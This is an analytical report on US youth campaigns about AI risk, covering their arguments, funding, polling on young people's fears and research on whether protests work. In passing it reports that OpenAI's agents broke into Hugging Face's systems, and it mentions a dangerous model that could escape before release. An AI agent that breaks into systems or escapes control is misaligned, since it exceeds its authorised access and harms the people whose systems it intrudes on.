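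The group wants governments to treat AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or aviation, with separate rules for each industry. It disagrees with groups focused on catastrophic risk about the facts as well as about priorities. Special laws for frontier models are mostly unnecessary if AI spreads slowly and stays under human control, but if it might not stay under control, rules for industries such as hospitals and banks won't address the main danger.

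The manifesto raises reasonable questions about who pays for research and whether the funding affects what gets studied. Its claim that existing harms are "strategically buried" is harder to defend, because it implies that someone is burying them on purpose, and the manifesto gives no evidence of that. It also lists longtermism among the speculative risks, although longtermism is a moral view about the importance of future generations.

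The editors of *Nature* made a similar case in 2023, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* argues in reply that the bar for taking a danger seriously should fall as the possible damage rises. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, which is worth some attention even if the event will probably never happen. But someone can invent a story with an enormous death toll about almost anything, so this reply works only if there is some reason to think the probability is as high as one in a thousand, which the critics dispute.

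*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also replies to the distraction argument, examining whether each supposed effect has occurred, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. One supposed effect is that such talk attracts investment. Investment did rise, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it made people both more eager to invest in AI and more afraid of it. Even if the warnings had brought in money, that wouldn't show that anyone had stopped working on bias.

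The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence on whether warnings of extinction serve their interests. The industry lobbied hard against SB 1047, and its super PAC spent millions to defeat the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. If the warnings simply served the companies, they should have welcomed such laws. Some executives may see vague warnings as good for business and still oppose enforceable rules. But that motive doesn't explain PauseAI's volunteers well, since they want the companies to stop.

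Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) shows that a campaigner can think AI executives are acting in their own interest and still think they are right about the danger. The digital rights group, which is not a youth organisation, published it days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when company leaders were talking about slowing down.

Some researchers argue that near-term harms can make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) calls such harms "existential risk factors" because they can worsen existing dangers. If deepfakes and recommendation algorithms left people unable to agree on basic facts, a government might struggle to respond to an engineered virus, even if AI had nothing to do with the virus. Someone who cares only about extinction would then have a reason to work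 on disinformation. However, this is a position paper, and it leaves it to others to estimate how likely any of this is. The size of the effect matters, since almost any social problem could make a disaster somewhat worse.

Encode's history gives the distraction argument some support. It used to campaign on police surveillance, and the laws it is now best known for concern frontier models. But it still works on children's safety. It is also unclear whether fear of catastrophe displaced the surveillance work or whether that work would have faded with the volunteer network anyway.

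The White House's March 2026 preemption proposal would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk but kept some protections against existing harms.

### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested part of the argument in three online experiments in 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The experiments had 10,800 participants, each of whom took part in only one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

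The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

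If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have rated these harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the readers' ratings minus the control group's, so a negative number would support the distraction argument.

| Question about immediate harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could AI cause them? (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
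| Could AI cause them? (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| How great would their impact be? (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

The P values show how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large, and researchers usually want a P value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them had been false, three or four would probably have met that threshold by luck, so the values in the table include a correction for the number of tests.

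Six of the seven differences are positive, and the only one that clearly passes the test suggests that reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. The exception is the impact question in the second experiment, where a fall of 0.42 points narrowly missed the threshold. That result deserves more attention than it gets in the paper's title, but it was probably due to chance, since the larger third experiment found no such fall.

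People who read the headlines about existential threats became more likely to think AI could cause them, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to do so. Surprisingly, they expected the two kinds of harm to have about equal impact if they occurred, even though one kind includes human extinction.

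This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws a much broader conclusion from it, that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". But the essay overlooks what the experiments left out, including competition for time and money. A survey respondent can rate both worries nine out of ten, but a student activist who spends Tuesday evening on a march about superintelligence can't spend it at a council meeting about police cameras. Donors have budgets, and a legislature has time for only so many bills. The experiments did not study activists, donors or legislators, and they measured opinions just after people had read five headlines, which can't show what years of such coverage might do.

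*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, interprets the result in the same limited way. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, since the public might keep worrying about surveillance while the officials and foundations that set those agendas turn to other issues. Finding out would require tracking grants, staff and legislative time over several years.

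Campaigners on near-term harms might have better reason to fear that their allies are using them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. A group whose real concern is extinction therefore has an incentive to recruit people by talking about layoffs and electricity bills, as Irreplaceable plans to do. This is fair if the group is open about its ultimate aim and also works on those issues. If it drops them once it has enough supporters, it will have distracted its recruits from near-term harms.

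### One moratorium, two sets of aims

The two camps agree most easily on a data centre moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on 25 March 2026. The moratorium would take effect immediately, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, and would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation, according to Understanding AI. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026) reported that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea.

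The sponsors appealed to both camps. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office called the bill a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes both the 2023 letter that asked companies to pause training and the later call to prohibit superintelligence. The American Association of University Professors also gave both sets of reasons when it endorsed the bill, saying it would protect "local communities and humanity".

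Most of the campaigning against new data centers is local. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes teenagers and their parents crowding into a zoning meeting in DeKalb County, Georgia, and conservative farmers blocking a site in Michigan. It presents them as the diverse working-class coalition the left has long wanted. More than 200 environmental groups have also called for a national moratorium, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*.

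Suppose a company runs ten data centres and wants to build two more, and better chips and training methods will double what each centre can do within a year. A moratorium would give people living near the two proposed sites everything they wanted. By the end of the year, the ten existing centres would still do the work of 20 of today's, compared with 24 if the company had built the other two. The company would have 17% less computing power than it had planned, but twice as much as it has now. This example, with its invented numbers, shows why PauseAI could welcome the measure and still regard it as far short of a pause. According to the AI Now Institute, the bill would also restrict upgrades to existing centres, which could slow the growth further, though researchers could still find better training methods.

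Other campaigners would get less, because OpenAI could keep supplying the military from its existing data centres, employers could keep replacing junior programmers, and companies could train models on Ash Emka's poems. The allies would come under more strain once someone offered them a deal.

| Offer in return for ending the moratorium | Residents and climate groups | Campaigners on catastrophic risk |
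| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean power, recycled water and a guarantee on electricity bills | Many would accept | They would gain nothing, since training could grow faster |
| An enforceable pause on frontier training, with new centres allowed for existing models | They would gain little | Many would accept |
| Moving the new centres abroad | Residents would be satisfied, but climate groups would not | They could be worse off if the other country had weaker oversight |
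| A federal law on privacy, jobs and children's safety | Some would accept | Most would refuse, unless it also covered frontier models |

The last offer matters most, because the moratorium is supposed to end when Congress passes a law, and the camps want different laws. ZNetwork's *Is the AI industry reformable* already argues from the left that the bill "does not think big enough", because it leaves the AI economy and its owners in place. It also considers the proposed federal review of AI products far too weak. Someone worried about extinction would object that such a review might come too late, since a dangerous model could escape before it became a product.

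The two camps also disagree about some facts. Opponents of data centres cite water more than anything else, and almost two-thirds of the speakers at one Michigan meeting mentioned it. Understanding AI and some AI safety advocates consider this concern greatly exaggerated because factories and farms use far more water. Understanding AI finds the complaint about electricity better founded. An AI safety campaigner who thinks the water claim is wrong but joins a local protest has to repeat it, keep quiet, or correct their new allies.

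Supporters of a data centre moratorium and supporters of strict frontier AI laws have already opposed each other in elections. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, a super PAC led by an AI safety advocate supported Representative Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, whom Bernie Sanders had endorsed, and Foushee narrowly won. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills, ran for Congress against Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. A student who wanted both policies would have had to decide which mattered more in these races.

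## Whom do these groups represent, and who pays for them?

Most young Americans share these groups' unease about AI, but they seem to worry less about extinction than about jobs, false information and losing the habit of thinking for themselves. None of the larger groups can show that young people chose it to speak for them. Their funding matters because an organisation without voting members may answer mainly to its donors.

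### What young Americans fear

The Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans under 30 feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, up from 31% in 2021. Among people aged 65 and over, the share rose from 43% to 59%, so the gap between the generations shrank from 12 points to four. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, so that news can't explain the rise.

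Work is a large part of it. In the same Pew survey, 73% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found Gen Z the most pessimistic generation about jobs, but CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to foresee job losses. The conflict is probably small. Pew's under-30s were about as likely as people aged 30 to 64 to expect fewer jobs, so a slight change in wording or sample could make them seem either more or less pessimistic than their elders.

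Young people are less pessimistic about their own prospects than about the country's. Harvard's Institute of Politics (Harvard IOP, 2025) asked about 2,000 people aged 18 to 29 what threatened their job prospects. AI was a major threat for 26% and a minor one for 33%, which put it ahead of outsourcing and well ahead of immigration. Asked about opportunities in general, 44% expected AI to take away more opportunities than it created, and 14% expected it to create more. 41% thought it would make work less meaningful.

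In the Harvard poll, about half of respondents trusted AI at least a fair amount to help with assignments, but only 23% trusted it to chat about their personal lives and give advice, and 18% to offer mental health support. The poll's questions on relationships measured trust rather than fear, and none of its AI questions covered extinction.

Harvard's latest poll surveyed 2,024 people between 30 September and 7 October 2026, ending two weeks before the walkout. *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) lists AI among the concerns behind young people's mood, along with war, billionaires, deportation tactics and corruption. The leading threats to their long-term financial security were the cost of living (79%), the power of large corporations (68%) and trade wars (68%). Irreplaceable's promise of "a stake" in AI's wealth suits that mood better than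 a warning about superintelligence would.

Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, although research suggests that AI has caused fewer job losses than this would imply.

### Where extinction ranks

An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, taken from 9 to 13 October 2026, is the most useful recent comparison. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase inequality. Human extinction came last, at 33%. The report doesn't give the extinction figure by age, but under-30s were the most negative overall, with 65% calling AI bad for society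 compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over.

The best source on how young people themselves rank AI risks is Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026), from an undergraduate-run research project. Its March survey covered 3,429 registered voters, 2,008 of them aged 18 to 34. For both young and old voters, the two greatest risks were AI-generated misinformation and people thinking less for themselves because they rely on AI. Compared with the whole electorate, young voters were far more concerned about AI's effect on the environment and put less emphasis on superintelligence, cyberattacks and the loss of manual jobs.

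An earlier YouGov poll seems to contradict the Yale result, since under-30s were twice as likely as people aged 65 and over to be at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The two results could both be right. Young people may worry more about extinction than older people do but still rank it below other issues, so they would appear relatively unconcerned in a poll that asks for a ranking. Yale also asked about superintelligence rather than extinction, and surveyed only registered voters.

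### How the wording changes the answer

The same YouGov poll shows how easily a question can produce concern. Before being asked about specific causes, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Concern about several specific causes, including AI, was higher. This is inconsistent, because anyone who fears extinction by AI also fears extinction, but naming a cause makes extinction easier to imagine.

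Far fewer people pick AI when a poll makes them choose between worries. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked respondents to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, and Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) asked respondents to name, in their own words, the national issue that concerned them most. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll that asked the same voters both types of question. The table also includes a separate YouGov survey about technology in general.

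| Question | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How great is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | Adults, October 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | 33% see a high risk |
| How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 3,008 registered voters, May–June 2026 (Jain) | 27% think it likely |
| How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | Americans (YouGov) | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
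| Which causes of extinction are most likely? (up to three) | 1,128 adult citizens, August 2025 (YouGov) | Nuclear war (55%) and climate change (34%) lead |
| What are your top two issues? | The same voters as in the second row (Jain) | 6% include AI |
| Which of these two issues matters more to your vote? (pairs from a list of 30) | 3,429 registered voters, March 2026 (Yale Youth Poll) | Voters chose AI 24% of the time, and the cost of living 84% |
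| Which national issue concerns you most? (open answer) | 2,018 people aged 18 to 29, March–April 2026 (Harvard IOP) | Economic issues 28%, war 17%; AI has no category of its own |

The results in the first two rows differ less than they appear to, because somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably call that a high risk and also call extinction unlikely. The October poll also came after a summer of bad news, though concern may have been growing for longer, as YouGov (2025) had already recorded an increase since March of that year.

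The gap between the second and fifth rows matters more for campaigners. More than nine in ten voters who thought AI was likely to end humanity left it out of their top two issues. They may not really believe it, or they may think politicians can do nothing about it. Either way, when PauseAI truthfully cites wide public agreement that the danger is real, a sceptical member of Congress can correctly reply that hardly anyone votes on it.

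Of these groups' demands, a data centre moratorium has the clearest support. In the October poll, 80% of under-30s opposed a new data centre in their own community, compared with 69% of people aged 65 and over. The Denver organisers who talked about data centres were much closer to young people's views than a speaker on loss of control over AI would have been.

### Students, and young people in Britain

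Students worry about learning as well as work. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of 1,572 members of Gen Z, taken in February and March. In the survey, 83% of adults and 74% of those still at school thought AI designed to speed up tasks was likely to make learning harder. Only 31% of respondents believed AI would help them come up with new ideas, down from 42% a year earlier. These answers are consistent with the complaints at SUNY Purchase and San Diego State.

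King's College London (2026) surveyed 1,000 British university students and 2,000 members of the public in April, and found that both male and female students were more positive about AI than the public were. More than half of the male students agreed that AI would improve their lives, while female students were less hopeful. In the United States, YouGov (2026) similarly found that 45% of under-30s thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over.

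It is hard to recruit young people to a simple cause if they use AI for coursework, expect it to eliminate jobs and hope to get richer from it. They might support rules on hiring software or a tax on AI profits and still oppose a freeze on AI development.

### Encode's donors

In October 2023 InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, used Encode's own website to list its funders as the Omidyar Network, America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation, the Princeton Prize in Race Relations and individual donors. The Omidyar Network, created by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, had supplied most of the early money. Encode was not yet a separate legal entity. It was a project of Future Incubator, which provides legal and financial services to young activists and belongs to the advocacy group March On and its youth-led Future Coalition. A 2024 interview on Encode's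 website attributes its funding to groups connected to Omidyar "and others". Neither account gives an amount.

Those donors do not fit well with the theory that money led Encode to focus on extinction risk. A prize for work on race relations has no obvious connection to superintelligence, and by January 2024 Revanur was already warning in interviews about loss of control. Her own explanation, that ChatGPT changed her mind, fits the dates better.

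But the list stops in 2023, when Encode was a network of volunteers. A professional staff of ten costs far more, so the donors who paid for that change matter more than the earlier ones. They might be listed in Encode's tax filings or foundations' grant databases. OpenAI sought much the same information through a hostile subpoena.

### Did donors steer campus groups towards extinction?

Campus AI safety groups have depended on few funders, first Open Philanthropy and now mostly Kairos. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

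Critics suspect that this money taught students to fear extinction, much as Critical AI argues that donors shape the wider discussion of AI. They can point to the MIT club's course, which leaves out discrimination, surveillance and data centres. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative also looks for founders who share its mission, so a student who wanted to start a club about police cameras would presumably get no help from it.

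But records kept by the clubs at the University of British Columbia and Georgia Tech suggest that such clubs find students who are already interested more often than they change minds.

Open Philanthropy's rule against political activity is also evidence against the claim that the clubs are a fake movement, since a donor trying to create one would be unlikely to bar its grantees from lobbying.

Donors probably had less influence on what individual students believed than on which beliefs came with office space, mentors and career opportunities, though that is still a lot of influence. A student worried about bail algorithms and a student worried about superintelligence may be equally sincere, but on many campuses only the second can join a funded club and get a research placement through it.

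### Irreplaceable and the charge of astroturfing

Astroturfing means presenting a campaign organised and funded from above as a spontaneous movement. The charge against Irreplaceable is based partly on the $2,000 a week it offered organisers, and Protos adds two more serious points.

On 27 August 2026, the day before Irreplaceable launched, the founder of an AI safety fellowship announced 14 new "AI Safety Communicators" to the effective altruism community. They included Irreplaceable's strategist, Jeremy Ornstein, and the announcement said Irreplaceable originated from the Center for AI Safety. Irreplaceable's privacy page names an Education Fund and an Action Fund, but the group's public pages don't identify who finances either fund.

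Protos is openly hostile, and it spends several lines on the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX without showing that he has any connection to Irreplaceable. Its account of the group's origin rests on one person's description. That description is compatible with KQED's account of the founders, because a project can begin in one organisation and recruit its leaders from others. If the description is accurate, the organisation behind the best-known statement on extinction helped to start a campaign that recruits people by appealing to their concerns about electricity bills. Irreplaceable isn't hiding its aim, since its website mentions existential risk, but a student who heard only the speeches about water and jobs might be surprised to learn of it.

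Protos did not print a reply from Irreplaceable. The nearest thing to a defence is a line in the group's recruitment material: "what's missing is coordinated action that forces the government to respond". On this view, people are already angry, and the paid organisers only help them act together. Polls support the claim that people are already angry. Two-thirds of Americans said in the October poll that the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 80% of young adults dislike data centres.

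Irreplaceable organised the walkout from the top down, but there is little sign that it hid its role, as astroturfing would require. It advertised the organisers' jobs and pay publicly online, and Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) named it as the national sponsor before the walkout began. Trade unions and environmental groups also pay organisers.

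The complaint that Irreplaceable does not name its donors is fairer. A student who joins a campaign against AI companies would reasonably want to know whether a rival of those companies, or someone with shares in one, is paying for it. Irreplaceable could settle the matter by publishing a list of its donors.

### Who decides, and who works for nothing?

A group can take a rich person's money and still belong to its members, so its donors only partly show whom it represents. The table covers the same four questions for each group and includes the New Haven art students for comparison.

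| Group | Who sets the demands? | Who gets paid? | Who could remove the leaders? | Would members act unpaid? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Encode** | Its professional staff | Ten staff | Presumably a board; it has no chapters to vote | Its volunteers did, until Encode gave up the network |
| **Campus AI safety groups** | Local organisers, usually on a mission their funders share | Some organisers, through grants | Graduation removes them all in the end; funders can withdraw support | Most do, though free dinners and desks help |
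| **PauseAI** | The global organisation, with room for national groups to adapt | Few people locally, as volunteers run most national groups | Unclear; national leaders approve new local groups | Yes |
| **Irreplaceable** | National staff, before the students joined | Campus organisers on short contracts | Not the students | They walked out unpaid, but with paid coaching |
| **New Haven art students** | Two students | Apparently nobody | Classmates, by ignoring them | Yes |

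Encode used to have a better claim to speak for young people than it has now. Revanur said in the 2024 interview that it ran workshops in high school and college classrooms, where its members asked students how they used AI and how they felt about it. Adam Billen, then its policy director, named deepfakes and disinformation as the most immediate worry, and Yale's pollsters found much the same two years later. But the workshops didn't give students a vote, and the staff decided what to do with their answers. It now makes more sense to judge Encode as a professional lobby that young people founded.

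PauseAI's best evidence of grassroots support is its members' unpaid work, which is hard for a paid campaign to fake. But unpaid work does not show who covers PauseAI's other costs, or that the group is democratic. The two members Holly Elmore expelled were free to start Stop AI. Starting a new group is the usual remedy in a movement where leaving is easier than winning a vote.

National staff wrote the demand for Irreplaceable's walkout before most of the students had heard of it, though the students chose what to talk about. The New Haven students wrote their own demand, but it concerned one school and one poster, and a national campaign can't easily work that way.

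### Who is missing?

Class walkouts leave out young people who aren't students. In Harvard IOP's spring survey, 20% of Americans aged 18 to 29 were attending a four-year college, and 58% were not enrolled anywhere.

The Boston protest drew on an unrepresentative group of universities. Of the seven its organisers named, six were private (MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Boston University, Wellesley and Tufts) and only UMass was public. Nationally, 71% of students at four-year colleges attend public ones. The walkout was more varied elsewhere and included public universities in Florida, Colorado and New York and two historically Black universities. Campus AI safety groups are more concentrated at leading universities than the walkout was, and their supporters measure progress by counting clubs at the top 100.

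The people left out may have the most to lose. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) cites a European Commission survey in which fear of losing work to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less educated workers. Yale found that less educated voters also use AI less: 41% of those with no education beyond high school never use it, compared with 15% of those with a graduate degree. A 22-year-old in a warehouse or call centre therefore has good reason to care about AI but little chance of meeting any of these groups, though a union or a local data centre campaign may reach them first.

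In the spring survey, only 13% of young people had attended a political rally or demonstration in the past year, and 8% had taken part in a political or issue-based organisation. Those who protest about AI also lean left. The walkout's youth partners included Sunrise and Gen-Z for Change. Young Americans as a whole are more divided, with 28% identifying as Democrats, 25% as Republicans and 44% as independents. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats of all ages saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans.

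Most of the world's young people live outside the countries where these groups campaign. Encode once counted members in 30 countries, and Revanur acknowledged in 2024 that in some places internet access was a more basic problem than anything on her list. Delegates at the United Nations youth summit made a similar point. American polls can't show whether young people in Tonga or the Bahamas would support a global pause, although the treaty PauseAI proposes would bind them too.

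## What is known about whether such campaigns work?

There seems to be no published experiment on the effects of AI protests. The best evidence comes from Germany's school climate strikes, which were large, frequent and widely reported, and shifted opinion and votes slightly. Campaigns can affect public opinion, legislators, companies and the people who take part, but success with one of these is little evidence of success with the others.

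### Public opinion and votes

Concern may rise after a march without the march having caused it, because whatever prompted people to march may also have worried those who stayed at home. To isolate the protest's effect, researchers need to compare people who differ only in their exposure to it.

Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, used a large German survey that interviews people all year round, so whether someone was interviewed just before or just after a protest was close to chance. The study covered 17 protests from 2016 to 2020 and 24,535 observations. In the two weeks after a protest, the share of people concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher than before it. The rise was 1.0 point for school strikes and 1.6 for blockades and other confrontational protests, but chance could easily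 explain that difference. No group became significantly less concerned.

The researchers counted only protests that made the evening news on Germany's two main public broadcasters, so a protest by two dozen people outside OpenAI's office would not have qualified. The effect was also larger when fewer people were already concerned, which might encourage AI campaigners. But a third of Americans consider extinction from AI a high risk, and at that level of concern the pattern would predict an implausible rise of eight or nine points from a single protest, far outside the range of the German data.

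Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, studied elections. They located 3,906 climate protests in 2019 and used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each county went to them. In counties where participation was one standard deviation higher, the Green Party gained an extra 0.76 percentage points. Its average vote had been 15.4%, so this was about 5% more Green votes. (The paper says 0.5%, apparently a slip.)

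Greener counties might have produced more protesters anyway, so the researchers also used rainfall data. Unusually heavy rain on 15 March 2019, the first global strike day, kept some people at home for reasons unrelated to politics. Using only the differences in participation that the rain caused, they estimated a gain of 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.85. The estimate from a more conventional version of the calculation was not statistically significant. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

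Many of the strikers were too young to vote. In a survey of 76,563 people, parents were more likely to intend to switch to the Greens where local protests were stronger, but there was no significant change among people without children at home. Children probably persuaded their parents, and university students living away from home have fewer chances to persuade theirs.

The ifo Institute's *Climate Protests Helped the Greens in Germany’s 2019–2021 Elections* attributes only 0.45 points of the Greens' 6.3-point gain to the protests, or about 7%. German voters worried about the climate also had an obvious party to choose, but American voters worried about AI do not. The climate strikes took place on 186 different days in 2019, whereas Irreplaceable's walkout lasted one day. Valentim compared how the Green vote changed in places with and without protests and found that repeated exposure to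 protests increased the effect.

### Messages about extinction

Researchers have tested messages about AI, but not AI protests. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. They showed each of their American respondents 15 random sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about extinction ranked last. Among respondents aged 18 to 24, extinction ranked fourth of the six themes.

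This method only ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if they all work. Choosing a sentence in a survey is also much easier than calling a legislator. The authors work in advocacy. In their own focus groups, people who feared losing their jobs rarely saw it as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which suggests a problem with campaigning on jobs. The authors think messages about extinction fail partly because people have no experience to compare it with. The test took place nine months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so a repeat might come out differently.

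A longer argument can change some people's estimates of the risk, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

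Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

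The study had no comparison group, the speaker was one of its authors, and people answered straight after hearing him. They had also chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates. The result fits with newcomers being persuadable if they will listen for an hour, but the flat results from the University of British Columbia's course suggest that any change in their views may not last or lead to new career plans.

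In a pilot by Wilson, who wants AI safety to become a mass movement, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risk after about three minutes of educational material. However, people who have just read alarming material can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Stop AI has blocked office entrances, while PauseAI forbids its protesters from breaking the law. Researchers call the more confrontational groups in a movement its radical flank, and they disagree about whether such groups make moderate ones look reasonable or damage the whole movement's reputation.

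*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an invented animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, others that it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group. Average support for the second group was 5.25 among those who had read about the radical tactics and 5.01 among those who had read about the moderate ones. The difference was much larger, and in the opposite direction, for the first group, whose average support was 2.99 with radical tactics and 3.94 with moderate ones.

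A second experiment, on climate groups, gave a similar result. In both experiments, the other group's radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by only about a seventh of a standard deviation. A radical aim, such as ending all use of animals, did not significantly raise that support. If that holds for AI, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would do little to make PauseAI look moderate.

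Other experiments had different results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that extreme tactics reduced support for the activists and for climate policies, and did not help a moderate group. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 Britons, in which such tactics turned people against the activists but not the cause.

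Surveys around real protests tend to find more favorable effects from radical tactics. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* describes interviews with 1,415 Britons before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But the study didn't assign awareness at random, and people who follow climate news more closely might have become both more aware and more supportive anyway.

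In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) suggest that the methods disagree because experiments usually capture a first reaction to an unfamiliar group, while the public encounters real groups repeatedly. They analysed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. More coverage of the radical group Last Generation was followed within a month by warmer comments about the school strikers on left-leaning sites and colder ones on right-leaning sites, but neither effect lasted. For AI campaigners who need Republican votes, that split matters more than the average effect.

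All this holds only if people can tell the groups apart. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, reporters looked into the suspect's links with both PauseAI and Stop AI, and many readers had probably not heard of either group before.

### Legislators, companies and the protesters themselves

Fabel and colleagues tested whether protest affects legislators by comparing German politicians' tweets across constituencies with more and less protest. When protest in a member's constituency was one standard deviation higher, the share of their tweets about climate rose by 7%, with Green members responding most. This shows that protest can get politicians to talk about an issue, mainly those who already agree with the protesters.

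*The Impacts of Climate Activism*, a review of 53 studies, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds strong evidence that activism affects public opinion and media coverage, but only moderate evidence that it gets policymakers to talk more about climate. Grist notes that one of the review's authors is an Extinction Rebellion activist. Academics also mostly study large and influential movements, so the literature probably overstates the effect of a typical protest.

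Just Stop Oil is closer in size to the AI protests. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that the group got far more British press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023 its small disruptions overshadowed an Extinction Rebellion march hundreds of times larger. Newspapers mostly covered the group as disorder or crime, and it did little to broaden awareness of climate change. But it made new oil and gas licences an issue politicians had to address, and it didn't turn the public against climate policy. A small group can apparently put one specific decision on the agenda. A data centre moratorium is specific enough to fit this pattern, unlike the students' freeze.

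On AI, the clearest legislative results are the state laws that Encode worked on, and Encode got those by lobbying.

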